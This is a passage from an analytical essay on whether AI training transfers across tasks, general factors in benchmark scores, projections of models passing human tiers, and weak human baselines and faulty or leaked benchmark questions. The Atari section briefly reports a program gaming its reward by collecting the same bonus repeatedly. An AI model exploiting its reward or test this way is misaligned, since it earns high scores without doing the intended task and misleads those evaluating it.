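Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised all three averages, as the deep hypothesis predicts. Imitation made the model much worse at ordinary language tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning strengthens some of the model's own attempts and changes little else. In answers to one word problem, Huan and colleagues found 15 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently from the reinforcement learning version, and 390 that it would have ranked differently from an imitation version. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage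 in models for DNA, RNA and proteins, where reinforcement learning after imitation helped most on problems outside the training domain.

But the gains in the table probably overstate how much reasoning ability transferred. About two thirds of the gain in other reasoning comes from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitation version made a similar jump. A model fresh from pretraining has had little practice answering questions in the required form, so it may fail a test for that reason alone. Any training that teaches it to finish with a clear answer could raise its score on many tests. The average gain on the other three reasoning tests was still substantial, at about 9.5 points.

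### Six subjects compared

Cheng and colleagues compared more subjects and tried to rule out this effect. They put together Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with automatic checks in six subjects:

- mathematics
- programming
- science
- logic puzzles
- simulation, which means predicting what a piece of code will do
- questions about tables

They trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from a single subject. They continued each run until accuracy stopped rising, so that every copy had time to learn how to present its answers. They then tested each copy on all six subjects.

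Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from other subjects, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only with training on the subject itself. Training on other subjects helped with easier mathematics and programming tests, helped much less with AIME and hard programming problems, and did almost nothing for the tests with the lowest initial scores.

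Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the pattern. The Qwen models' pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so practice in almost any subject could bring out skills they had learned from it. The data included far fewer logic puzzles, so the models had less skill in them to bring out. The researchers did not vary the pretraining, so they could not test this explanation directly.

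If they are right, each of the two hypotheses describes part of what happens. A shared ability to work through problems step by step seems to help when the model already has relevant knowledge, but someone has to provide the missing training when it has little.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full Guru collection scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, while three other models trained on mathematics or on science and technology scored 1.0% or less. Because the test gives partial credit, scores this low are suspicious and may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Across 17 tests, the Guru model averaged 43.3%, and the best of the others averaged 35.4%.

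Two of the 17 tests fell outside all six training subjects, and the smaller Guru model had no advantage on them. It scored 35.8% on following instructions and 18.6% on a mixed test called LiveBench, while the rival trained on science and technology scored 39.6% and 19.8%. The 32-billion-parameter version did lead on LiveBench, by 34.3% to 28.8%. Two tests are too few to support a firm conclusion, but these results don't seem to show a general ability that improves performance on every task.

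### Less encouraging results

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found less transfer. They compared 18 open models with the same models before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, and subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Accuracy rose by 2.87 points on average in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

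Outside the subjects they were trained on, the models' changes ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, and six of the 18 models improved. The median change was a loss of about 2.5 points, so a few large losses are not the only reason the average is negative.

Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. None improved significantly on the other areas taken together. Training on mathematics helped with programming, but neither mathematics nor programming training helped with law, medicine or finance. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on a model from Meta's Llama family, however, it gained 6.5 points at mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, both statistically significant.

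Unlike Huan and colleagues, Hu and colleagues left out models fresh from pretraining and started from ones that could already follow instructions. This may explain much of the disagreement, because those models had less to gain from learning how to answer questions. It also supports the suspicion that some of the apparent transfer in other experiments comes from learning the form of a good answer.

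Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training on checkable problems with training on open-ended conversations, where a second model trained on human preferences supplied the reward. Training on conversations also greatly improved reasoning and programming. Training on checkable problems improved reasoning, but its gains in conversation levelled off far below those from conversation training. So progress on checkable problems is weak evidence of equal progress on the open-ended work that most people are paid to do.

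### Agents in unfamiliar surroundings

More recent experiments test agents, which take many steps and react to the result of each. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five environments: online shopping, web search, household chores, a crafting game and a simple grid world. They trained two models in one environment at a time and tested them in all five.

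Scores rose by between 14.9 and 78.6 points in the environment where a model had trained. The average change across the other four environments ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.7. Averaged over all ten training runs, the gain was about 46 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others, so roughly a fourteenth of the improvement carried over. Training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another, as when one model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after it had trained in the grid world.

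Training transfers better between environments that have more in common. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, a 2026 paper about agents that work by typing commands to a computer, divides this work into eight areas. Training agents on only two, debugging and system administration, improved their performance in areas they had not practised, such as data processing and numerical work. Training on four areas worked as well as training on all eight. The agents also changed how they worked in the unpractised areas, which suggests that they had learned habits useful across this kind of work.

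*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a similar result for agents that use software tools. Training on about 2,000 artificial tasks raised scores on two outside benchmarks by 7.8 and 9.8 points, and scores in mathematics, science and programming held steady or rose slightly.

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) measured how much training on some tasks helps with others that are less similar. The researchers generated families of artificial problems and trained a model on some of the families. Its average score rose by 0.56 on new problems from the same families and by 0.63 on unfamiliar but closely related families. On families where the decisions had a different structure or the model could investigate less, the gains were only 0.24 and 0.16. The training also helped on three benchmarks from other researchers, including one where the model ran a simulated shop and did 3.4 times as well as before.

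A study of one model's internal features gives the deep hypothesis some support. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) identified features in a small Qwen model that seemed to help it across several tasks. The researchers then switched these features off and tested the model on selected questions from two benchmarks that they had not used to find the features. Its performance fell by 24.5 points on logical reasoning and 17.6 on everyday physics. Strengthening the same features in the original model raised its performance on both. Some of what the model learned was therefore useful for more than one task, but a result from one small model gives little evidence of how widely such features help across tasks.

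Most of these experiments use models much smaller than those of the leading companies, and many train on a single subject. Larger models trained on thousands of kinds of task may transfer more. Hu and colleagues saw no sign of this in the model sizes they compared. Gains in the training subjects grew faster with size than gains in other subjects. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that training on several subjects together causes little interference and that reasoning-heavy subjects help one another. A developer can therefore add subjects without losing much performance in others, even if each one needs its own training.

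### What developers pay for

Scores can also rise together because AI companies spend more on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its findings, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. More computing allows larger models, more pretraining and more attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning, all of which help with many tasks.

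Developers also buy tasks to train on. A supplier might build a copy of a spreadsheet program, write instructions such as "make a table of revenue by region", and add a program that checks the result. Barber and Denain report that a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000, and that a realistic copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such training environments over the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would pay for 500,000 tasks.

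This spending looks like evidence for the contingent world, though it is not conclusive. If training on mathematics made a model good at spreadsheets, nobody would need to pay for spreadsheet tasks. One supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Burnham notes, however, that developers might buy specialised tasks even if reinforcement learning transfers very well. A company might want 500,000 different tasks because variety teaches general habits, or because customers will pay for the last few points of reliability on spreadsheets.

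### A task nobody has trained on

The two hypotheses differ most in their predictions about new tasks. Suppose someone invents a task that appears in no training data and tests each new generation of models on it. In the deep world, scores should rise along with scores on other benchmarks, and a model's general level should predict its result. In the contingent world, scores should stay flat until a developer trains for the task, and then rise quickly.

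The transfer experiments suggest something in between. Training on other tasks should help with a new task if the new task resembles those developers already train on and the model's training data includes a lot about the subject. A new kind of programming problem would probably meet both conditions. Models would probably improve much more slowly at a task that has unfamiliar rules, requires different kinds of actions and has little written about it.

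The answer also affects how far success at one task predicts success at another. If the deep hypothesis is right, a model that beats people at one difficult task should soon beat them at others without special training, which is the system reading. Under the contingent hypothesis, machines may still pass people at task after task, but only where someone has the money, the data and a reliable way to check results, which would support the method reading. Burnham sees no obvious limit in principle to training on everything, but under the contingent hypothesis progress would slow if investment did.

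He proposes testing models on something unusual and seeing whether their scores follow the general trend. But outsiders don't know what is in a model's training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Tests on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

A model could do without earlier training on a task if it learned the task while doing it, as people do. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested this by having models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. As of July 2026, there was little evidence that they learned from experience. A business with an unusual task may therefore have to wait for a developer to train a model on similar work, or pay for the training itself.

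## Do test scores show one general ability or several?

Training experiments show how far practice in one subject helps with another, but most use small models. Benchmark scores cover hundreds of models, including the largest. If models that do well on one test nearly always do well on the rest, a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, can account for much of the variation in scores. Several analyses have found such a factor among language models. It is fairly good at predicting how models rank against each other, but poor at predicting how they compare with people.

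### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number that summarises its scores on many benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that each model $m$ has one capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ has one difficulty $D_b$, and they predict the score from the difference:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

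The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that stays near 0 for models far too weak for the benchmark, rises in the middle, and levels off near 1 for models far too strong for it. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI compares the method to Elo ratings in chess, which can be given to puzzles as well as players.

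The scale needs a fixed point, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, which gives it an expected WinoGrande score of $\sigma(1.60) = 1/(1 + e^{-1.60}) \approx 83\%$. GPT-5 at high effort has an estimated capability of 2.65 and an expected score of 93%. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score $\sigma(3 \times (1.60 - 2.5)) = \sigma(-2.7) \approx 6\%$, and GPT-5 would score $\sigma(0.45) \approx 61\%$. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on WinoGrande and 55 points on the harder benchmark.

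A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks, much as games between two pools of players make their Elo ratings comparable.

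The public index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As with Elo ratings, only differences between scores are meaningful, and there is no maximum. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models. That figure somewhat overstates the number's predictive power, because the program had used the same scores to estimate the capabilities. A better check is to predict something that was not among the inputs. The research organisation METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a person would take. Capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length, while individual benchmarks accounted for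 a median of 62%.

Some of the prediction errors varied by company. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

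### How large the general factor is

The index assumes one dimension, but researchers can use principal component analysis to estimate how many dimensions the scores need. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. To decide which of these sums, called components, are real, researchers usually compare them with the components of random data of the same size.

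When Epoch AI applied this to the scores behind its index, the first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, as one would expect of a general factor. The second component was only about as large as chance might produce. It gave high scores to models that were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but comparatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Chance would be unlikely to sort models by company this way, so the second dimension is probably real, even if it is small.

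A separate analysis by Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as a mathematics test and a programming test. (The notes on method reverse these figures, but the main text makes clear that agreement was higher within categories.) Models' ranks on one benchmark therefore typically predict their ranks on a benchmark from another category nearly as well as on one from the same category.

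Other researchers have found even larger general factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and the comparison with random data did not support adding a second. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

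The figures of 50%, 75% and 90% differ partly because the tests differ. Krakauer's five tests are all written, with fairly short answers, while Epoch AI's collection also includes video, computer games and office work. The more alike the tests are, the larger the general factor tends to be, so no single percentage describes the generality of AI models.

Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer notes that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores. Psychologists still disagree about what the pattern means. Spearman thought there was a single underlying ability, but in 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the correlations could also arise if each test drew on many small abilities and the tests shared some of them. A general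 factor among AI models is equally ambiguous, because it would appear under both the "deep" and "contingent" hypotheses.

### Why the agreement may be misleading

Across a school, children's heights and vocabularies are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Among children of the same age, the correlation would be much weaker. Language models' test scores present a similar problem, since newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. Even if developers improved two skills through separate work, scores on those skills would still be strongly correlated across models released from 2019 to 2025.

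Krakauer dealt with this in two ways. First, he estimated how each test score rose with release date and kept only the difference between each model's actual score and the score expected for its date. Second, he analysed models released within about a year of each other. The results for his five tests were as follows:

| Models | Number | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All, original scores | 19 | 90% |
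| All, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

A large general factor remains after both checks. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, all ten correlations between the tests were still positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, so some models are better all round than others of the same age.

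The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop in this share from 92% to 77%. Models' rankings became less similar from one test to another, although their scores on the general factor kept rising. He thinks the rankings diverged because companies had started to specialise instead of all training larger models in much the same way. On a smaller set of four tests, the share fell further, to 64%, for models released from September 2024 onwards, but only four models had all the necessary scores.

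The correlations may also have fallen because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, putting more models near the top of the easier tests. When models score almost the same, chance makes up more of the remaining difference, which lowers the correlations even without any specialisation. With seven models in each period, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

Krakauer also argues that models gain some skills at the expense of others. When he subtracted the general factor from the scores, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction produces most of this result. All five tests count about equally towards the general factor, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that scores above expectation on one test must therefore score below it on another. The correlations between the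 tests will then average about −0.25 even without a trade-off.

Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53). These correlations are more informative because they suggest a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. However, no second factor passed Krakauer's comparison with random data, so the evidence for this difference is tentative.

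Model size can create a general factor, just as release date can. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which people submitted models. Ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor that seemed to be little more than a proxy for parameter count. When he accounted for size separately, that factor disappeared. A factor that tracks size is still useful for forecasting, because developers can build larger models and expect gains on many tests, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an ability that the tests measure.

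*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 entries from the same leaderboard and found that about 40% of the variance was linked to size. It also compared six ways of organising the abilities behind the answers, and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks described the data well. When predicting answers that had been held back, this combination rated a correct answer as more likely to be right than an incorrect one about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. The benchmarks therefore overlap a great deal in what they measure, but each also measures something the others don't.

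The 4,000 entries also provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent models would, because many were modified copies or mixtures of a few original models. Fifty slightly modified copies of the same model will have similar strengths and weaknesses, so counting them separately makes the pattern look more certain than it is.

In other studies, too few models took the same tests. Epoch AI computed rank correlations for any two benchmarks that had at least five models in common. Two unrelated rankings of five models would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. For its principal component analysis, it filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which probably makes the models' profiles look more consistent than they are.

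The choice of tests matters most for predicting success at new tasks, because benchmarks are not a random sample of what people do. Ho and colleagues say their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and is far from covering all economically useful work. A factor that predicts results across these tests may not predict results on an unusual task. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a classic intelligence test that involves completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 ordinary benchmarks. Scores on their full set of tests, which also covered tracking hidden objects and adapting to changing rules, had a correlation of 0.86 with that average. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models, but they show how much the answer can depend on the test.

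### Adding people to the scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed people on the same single scale of capability as models. It treated each human tier as another model and estimated its capability from published human scores. It then drew a straight line through the capabilities of the leading models over time to estimate when they passed each tier.

| Test-taker | Capability | Estimated crossing |
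|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 | – |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | – |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

The first three tiers are about one unit apart, and the leading models took 14 or 15 months to cover each gap. The gap between the domain expert and the top performer is twice as large, so at the same speed it would take 29 months to cover, until October 2027. If this were right, AI would have gone from the level of the average person to that of the best people in less than five years, whereas chess programs took about five decades to go from beginner level to beyond the best human.

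The projection depends heavily on the top performer's estimated capability, which is based on only two human scores, both 90%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored one on a mathematics test, and the best GeoBench player scored the other. The Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028, which doesn't account for uncertainty about the top performer's capability.

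The neat order of the tiers also depends on which benchmarks the Lab used. It removed eight of the original 38: ARC-AGI, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, VPCT and WinoGrande. These tests are easy for people, but several have been hard for machines. When the Lab used all 38, these eight caused the average person to rank above the domain expert.

Part of the problem was missing data. The Lab tried assuming skilled generalists and experts would get 100% wherever average people got more than 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average person, but the average person still seemed too capable. Average people hadn't taken most of the hard tests, so the program had little data to lower their estimate.

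But better data would not remove the underlying difficulty, which is that a single scale requires the same tests to be hard for everyone. A person who can solve a graduate-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a simple question about where objects are, but a language model that solves the same problem may fail the simple question. Removing the eight tests makes the tiers line up by leaving out many of the tasks on which people and machines differ most, so the resulting dates apply at best to the technical and scientific questions that remain.

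### People and models find different things hard

Haznitrama and colleagues tested this difference by giving people and models versions of the same tasks. In one task, the player searches a set of boxes for a hidden token. Each time the player finds the token, it moves to a box that has not held it before, so the player must track which boxes could still hold it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the player makes pointless moves or leaves tokens unfound.

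Eleven people averaged 0.88 on the hard picture version when they had to rely on memory. When they could look at a record of their earlier moves, they averaged 0.98 across all versions. The models always had this record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version. In one comparison, adding a written description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. Unlike the people, who had trouble remembering, the models had trouble using information they had been given, especially in pictures.

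In a published study, people had got 81% right on the picture version of the shape-completion test, but nine participants got only about 44% right on a version that used letters and symbols. Models generally did better with text. A comparison of people and machines on the "same" intelligence test could therefore favour either side, depending on how the researcher presents the questions.

The researchers also compared each model's pattern of strong and weak results with the human pattern. Eight of the ten models showed little similarity to people or tended to do relatively well where people did badly. A system with such an uneven profile is far above people at some tasks and below them at others that people find easier. The two exceptions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched the human pattern about as well as one person matched another. They were also the strongest models, so the profile may become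 more human as models improve, though two models and eleven people are too few to establish a trend.

### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the Lab published a new version of its scale that gives every model and human tier four abilities, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$. Each benchmark has four weights, $a_1$ to $a_4$, which set how much each ability counts. With $d$ for difficulty and $g$ for the score that guessing would earn, the expected score is

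$$g + (1 - g)\,\sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d)$$

On a multiple-choice test with four options, $g$ is 0.25. Two test-takers can get the same score in different ways, because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The Lab could now put back the tests that people find easy. The new version predicted scores it had not been fitted to much better than a single scale did.

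The program did not know in advance what the four abilities were. The Lab named them after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models at the end of August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human tier | Already past |
| Agentic work (long tasks with many steps) | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists | Committee of experts by mid-2027 |
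| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above the average person, below experts | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown | None |

The first version gave a single date, October 2027, for when AI would pass top performers. With four abilities, the projected date has already passed for scientific questions and is nearly two years away for puzzles. There is no projection for the ability measured by the older tests because the benchmarks that best define it had no results for any model released after mid-2024.

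The scientific result is less impressive than it looks. On one chemistry benchmark, specialists scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But by this measure every model since 2023 has been above the human tiers, including models that were clearly not great scientists. The Lab thinks these benchmarks mostly reward remembering facts from across a whole field, and a specialist knows only part of one. Research also requires other skills.

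The estimates for the other abilities are uncertain because there are so few scores. Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled, and the average test-taker has about six results. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit such sparse data equally well. When the Lab let the program estimate everything freely, the four abilities it found differed from run to run.

To get a stable answer, the Lab added two assumptions: domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and, unless the data show otherwise, each new model improves on earlier ones in the same family. All ten runs then produced the same four abilities, but four runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six. In those four, leading models will soon have passed every human tier in agentic work but are still below the average person at puzzles. These four runs fit the scores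 as well as the six used for the table.

The puzzle projections depend heavily on the first assumption. The Lab's list of human scores contains no result from a domain expert or top performer on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three benchmarks that best define this ability. The experts' lead over the best models therefore comes largely from assuming that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists, who scored 98% on ARC-AGI. That assumption is reasonable, but without expert scores on these tests, "spring 2027" seems too precise a date for models to pass the experts.

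### What a general factor predicts about passing people

A general factor helps predict which models will do well. If a new model beats its predecessors on most existing benchmarks, it will probably beat them on another similar benchmark. This is useful evidence for the field reading, because it suggests progress will usually be broad. It also somewhat supports the system reading, since the best model at one kind of test tends to be among the best at others.

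It does not reveal which tasks machines will pass people at first. Suppose a single number described every model perfectly, and consider two benchmarks, both with a slope of 2. The first has a difficulty of 1 for models, and people score 50% on it. The second has a difficulty of 3, and people score 95%. A model reaches 50% on the first when its capability is 1. To reach 95% on the second, it needs

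$$C = 3 + \frac{\ln(0.95/0.05)}{2} \approx 4.47$$

Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, machines would pass people on the second benchmark more than six years after passing them on the first, even though people find the second far easier and the general factor is as strong as possible.

We therefore need to know how hard a task is for models and how well people do it to predict when models will overtake people. We can learn both from past results on that task, but not from a high average on other benchmarks. When models passed specialists at graduate-level science, it was a good sign that their scores on abstract puzzles would rise too, but it gave little indication of when they would overtake people on those puzzles.

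## Does beating the human score on a test mean being better at the work?

Most claims that a machine is better than people at some kind of work start from a test score. To get from the score to the work, one has to assume four things:

1. The human score shows how well capable people do on the test.
2. The answer key is right, and the machine has not seen it.
3. A high average means that the machine has no serious weak spots.
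4. The test covers most of what the work involves.

Each assumption has failed in at least one well-known case. Some failures only made machines seem to surpass humans a few years earlier than they did, while others bear on whether the machine can do the work at all.

### Weak human scores

Machines supposedly passed people in 2015 on ImageNet, a test of naming objects in photographs. The human error rate, 5.1%, came from one person. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues tested two people in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The first, who set the 5.1% rate, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, choosing from a list of 1,000 categories with 13 example photographs for each. The second practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. Nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right category on the list, so the test measured familiarity with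 the list as well as the ability to recognise objects.

With 1,500 images, the first person's error rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.051 \times 0.949}{1500}} \approx 0.0057,$$

or about 0.6 percentage points. The error rate of Microsoft's network, 4.94%, was only 0.16 points lower, so the network had in effect tied with one person. Its developers, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, warned that the result did not show that machines were better at recognising objects in general. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), still gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human", though the other trained human made errors at more than twice that rate.

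Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) set up a better comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Allowing the usual five guesses makes some questions trivial, because ImageNet has five categories of turtle and a program can name all five. The researchers therefore allowed one guess and counted it as right if it named anything in the picture. Five people trained for about two months and then labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set made by closely following the original procedure.

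| Test-taker | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an older network | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best network in the study | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Weakest of the five people | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Best of the five people on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All five people beat the networks of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points. They were the study's own authors, and three of them had earlier helped decide which labels counted as correct. The other two had not seen the images before, and both still beat the best network on ImageNet, one of them by only 0.2 points.

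Networks passed the best of these people soon afterwards. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, tested a newer network on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. It got 98.6% right, against 97.4% for the best person. The lead came from animals and other organisms, where the network scored 98.4% and the person 95.4%. On objects, the person scored 99.0% and the network 98.8%, a difference of about one image. ImageNet includes 118 categories of dog, so a dog-show judge might have done better. The stronger human baseline therefore moved the date when networks overtook people from 2015 to between 2020 and 2022, but it still did not represent the best people in the world.

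The human baseline for Atari video games was too low by a much larger margin. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found that the median world record for 58 games was about 4,400% on the usual scale, where the human tester's score is 100%. Rainbow, a leading program, had a median of about 200%, which made it look twice as good as a person. When the researchers set the world record at 100% instead, their improved version of Rainbow had a median of 3.1% and beat the record in only four games.

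Some of these failures came from how the program learned. In training, every reward counted as at most one point, so a strike in *Bowling* was worth no more than one pin, and the program learned to knock the pins down one by one. In *Bank Heist*, it collected the same bonus over and over until time ran out. Few people would play either game this way. The rules of the comparison also mattered, because researchers often stopped each game after 30 minutes, while record holders had played for hours. Without a time limit, the improved program beat four records instead of one.

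World records are a harsh standard in one respect, because a record is the best game anyone has registered, while the program's score was an average over 100 games. Even so, *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports beating 24 records after a billion frames of training, or about 193 days of play. Eight years after DeepMind announced "human-level" control in Atari games, the program had still not beaten the record in more than half of the 57 games.

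GPQA Diamond's two expert baselines probably differ partly because of how its creators chose the questions. They favoured questions that experts got right and skilled people from other fields got wrong, so the scores of their own test-takers partly reflect that choice. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists those scores as 81.2% for experts and 21.9% for the others, while guessing among four options would earn 25%. The specialists OpenAI later recruited had no part in choosing the questions, so their 69.7% is probably the fairer estimate.

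The best models have since passed both figures. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92%, two years after the company's earlier model had scored 39%.

In a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines for AI tests. They concluded, according to a summary by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI. In the Lab's own list, the human score of 83.7% on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, comes from nine people, and the perfect score on VPCT, a set of visual puzzles, comes from three volunteers. A small or poorly chosen sample matters most when the machine is only slightly ahead, and much less once the machine has beaten every plausible estimate of the human score.

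### Faulty and leaked questions

A test can also mislead because its answers are wrong. ImageNet's creators showed people a photograph with one proposed label and asked them to confirm it. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) instead asked people to choose among several possible labels, because a label can seem acceptable to people until they see a better one.

Vasudevan and colleagues checked all 676 apparent mistakes that one network made on 20,000 images. In 298 cases (44%), the network was right, the picture was unclear or the official label was wrong. For example, calling an unbaked bagel a bagel was counted as a mistake because the official label was "dough". Faulty labels therefore made the network look worse than it was. But the reviewers judged that about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle, would be obvious to a person who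 knew the categories. The average score of nearly 98% didn't show that some of the mistakes were ones people would hardly ever make.

Tests designed to be hard for machines can have a larger share of faulty questions than ordinary tests. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions on a test have a wrong answer key, and a model fails all 50, along with 95 of the 950 sound questions. If a researcher builds a "hard" test from these 145 failures, about 34% of its questions will be faulty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, have a wrong label. The estimate is rough because part of it depends on one annotator, who found many of the images unclear.

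Language model benchmarks also contain invalid questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for questions with unusual patterns of answers, such as those that strong models fail and weak ones pass, and had experts check them. The rate of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42% across benchmarks.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check whether models have fixed real software bugs. The company examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. That means at least 16% of the whole benchmark has this flaw.

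OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Leaked problems and faulty tests are especially misleading together. Suppose the tests require a particular function name that the instructions never mention. A skilled programmer will probably choose a different name and fail, while a model that has memorized the published solution will pass. The model would then outscore the programmer because of memory, not skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

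Leaked test data does not always raise scores. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images also appeared in its training set, each with a different label there. When they retrained a large network without the duplicates, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.8% to 97.4%.

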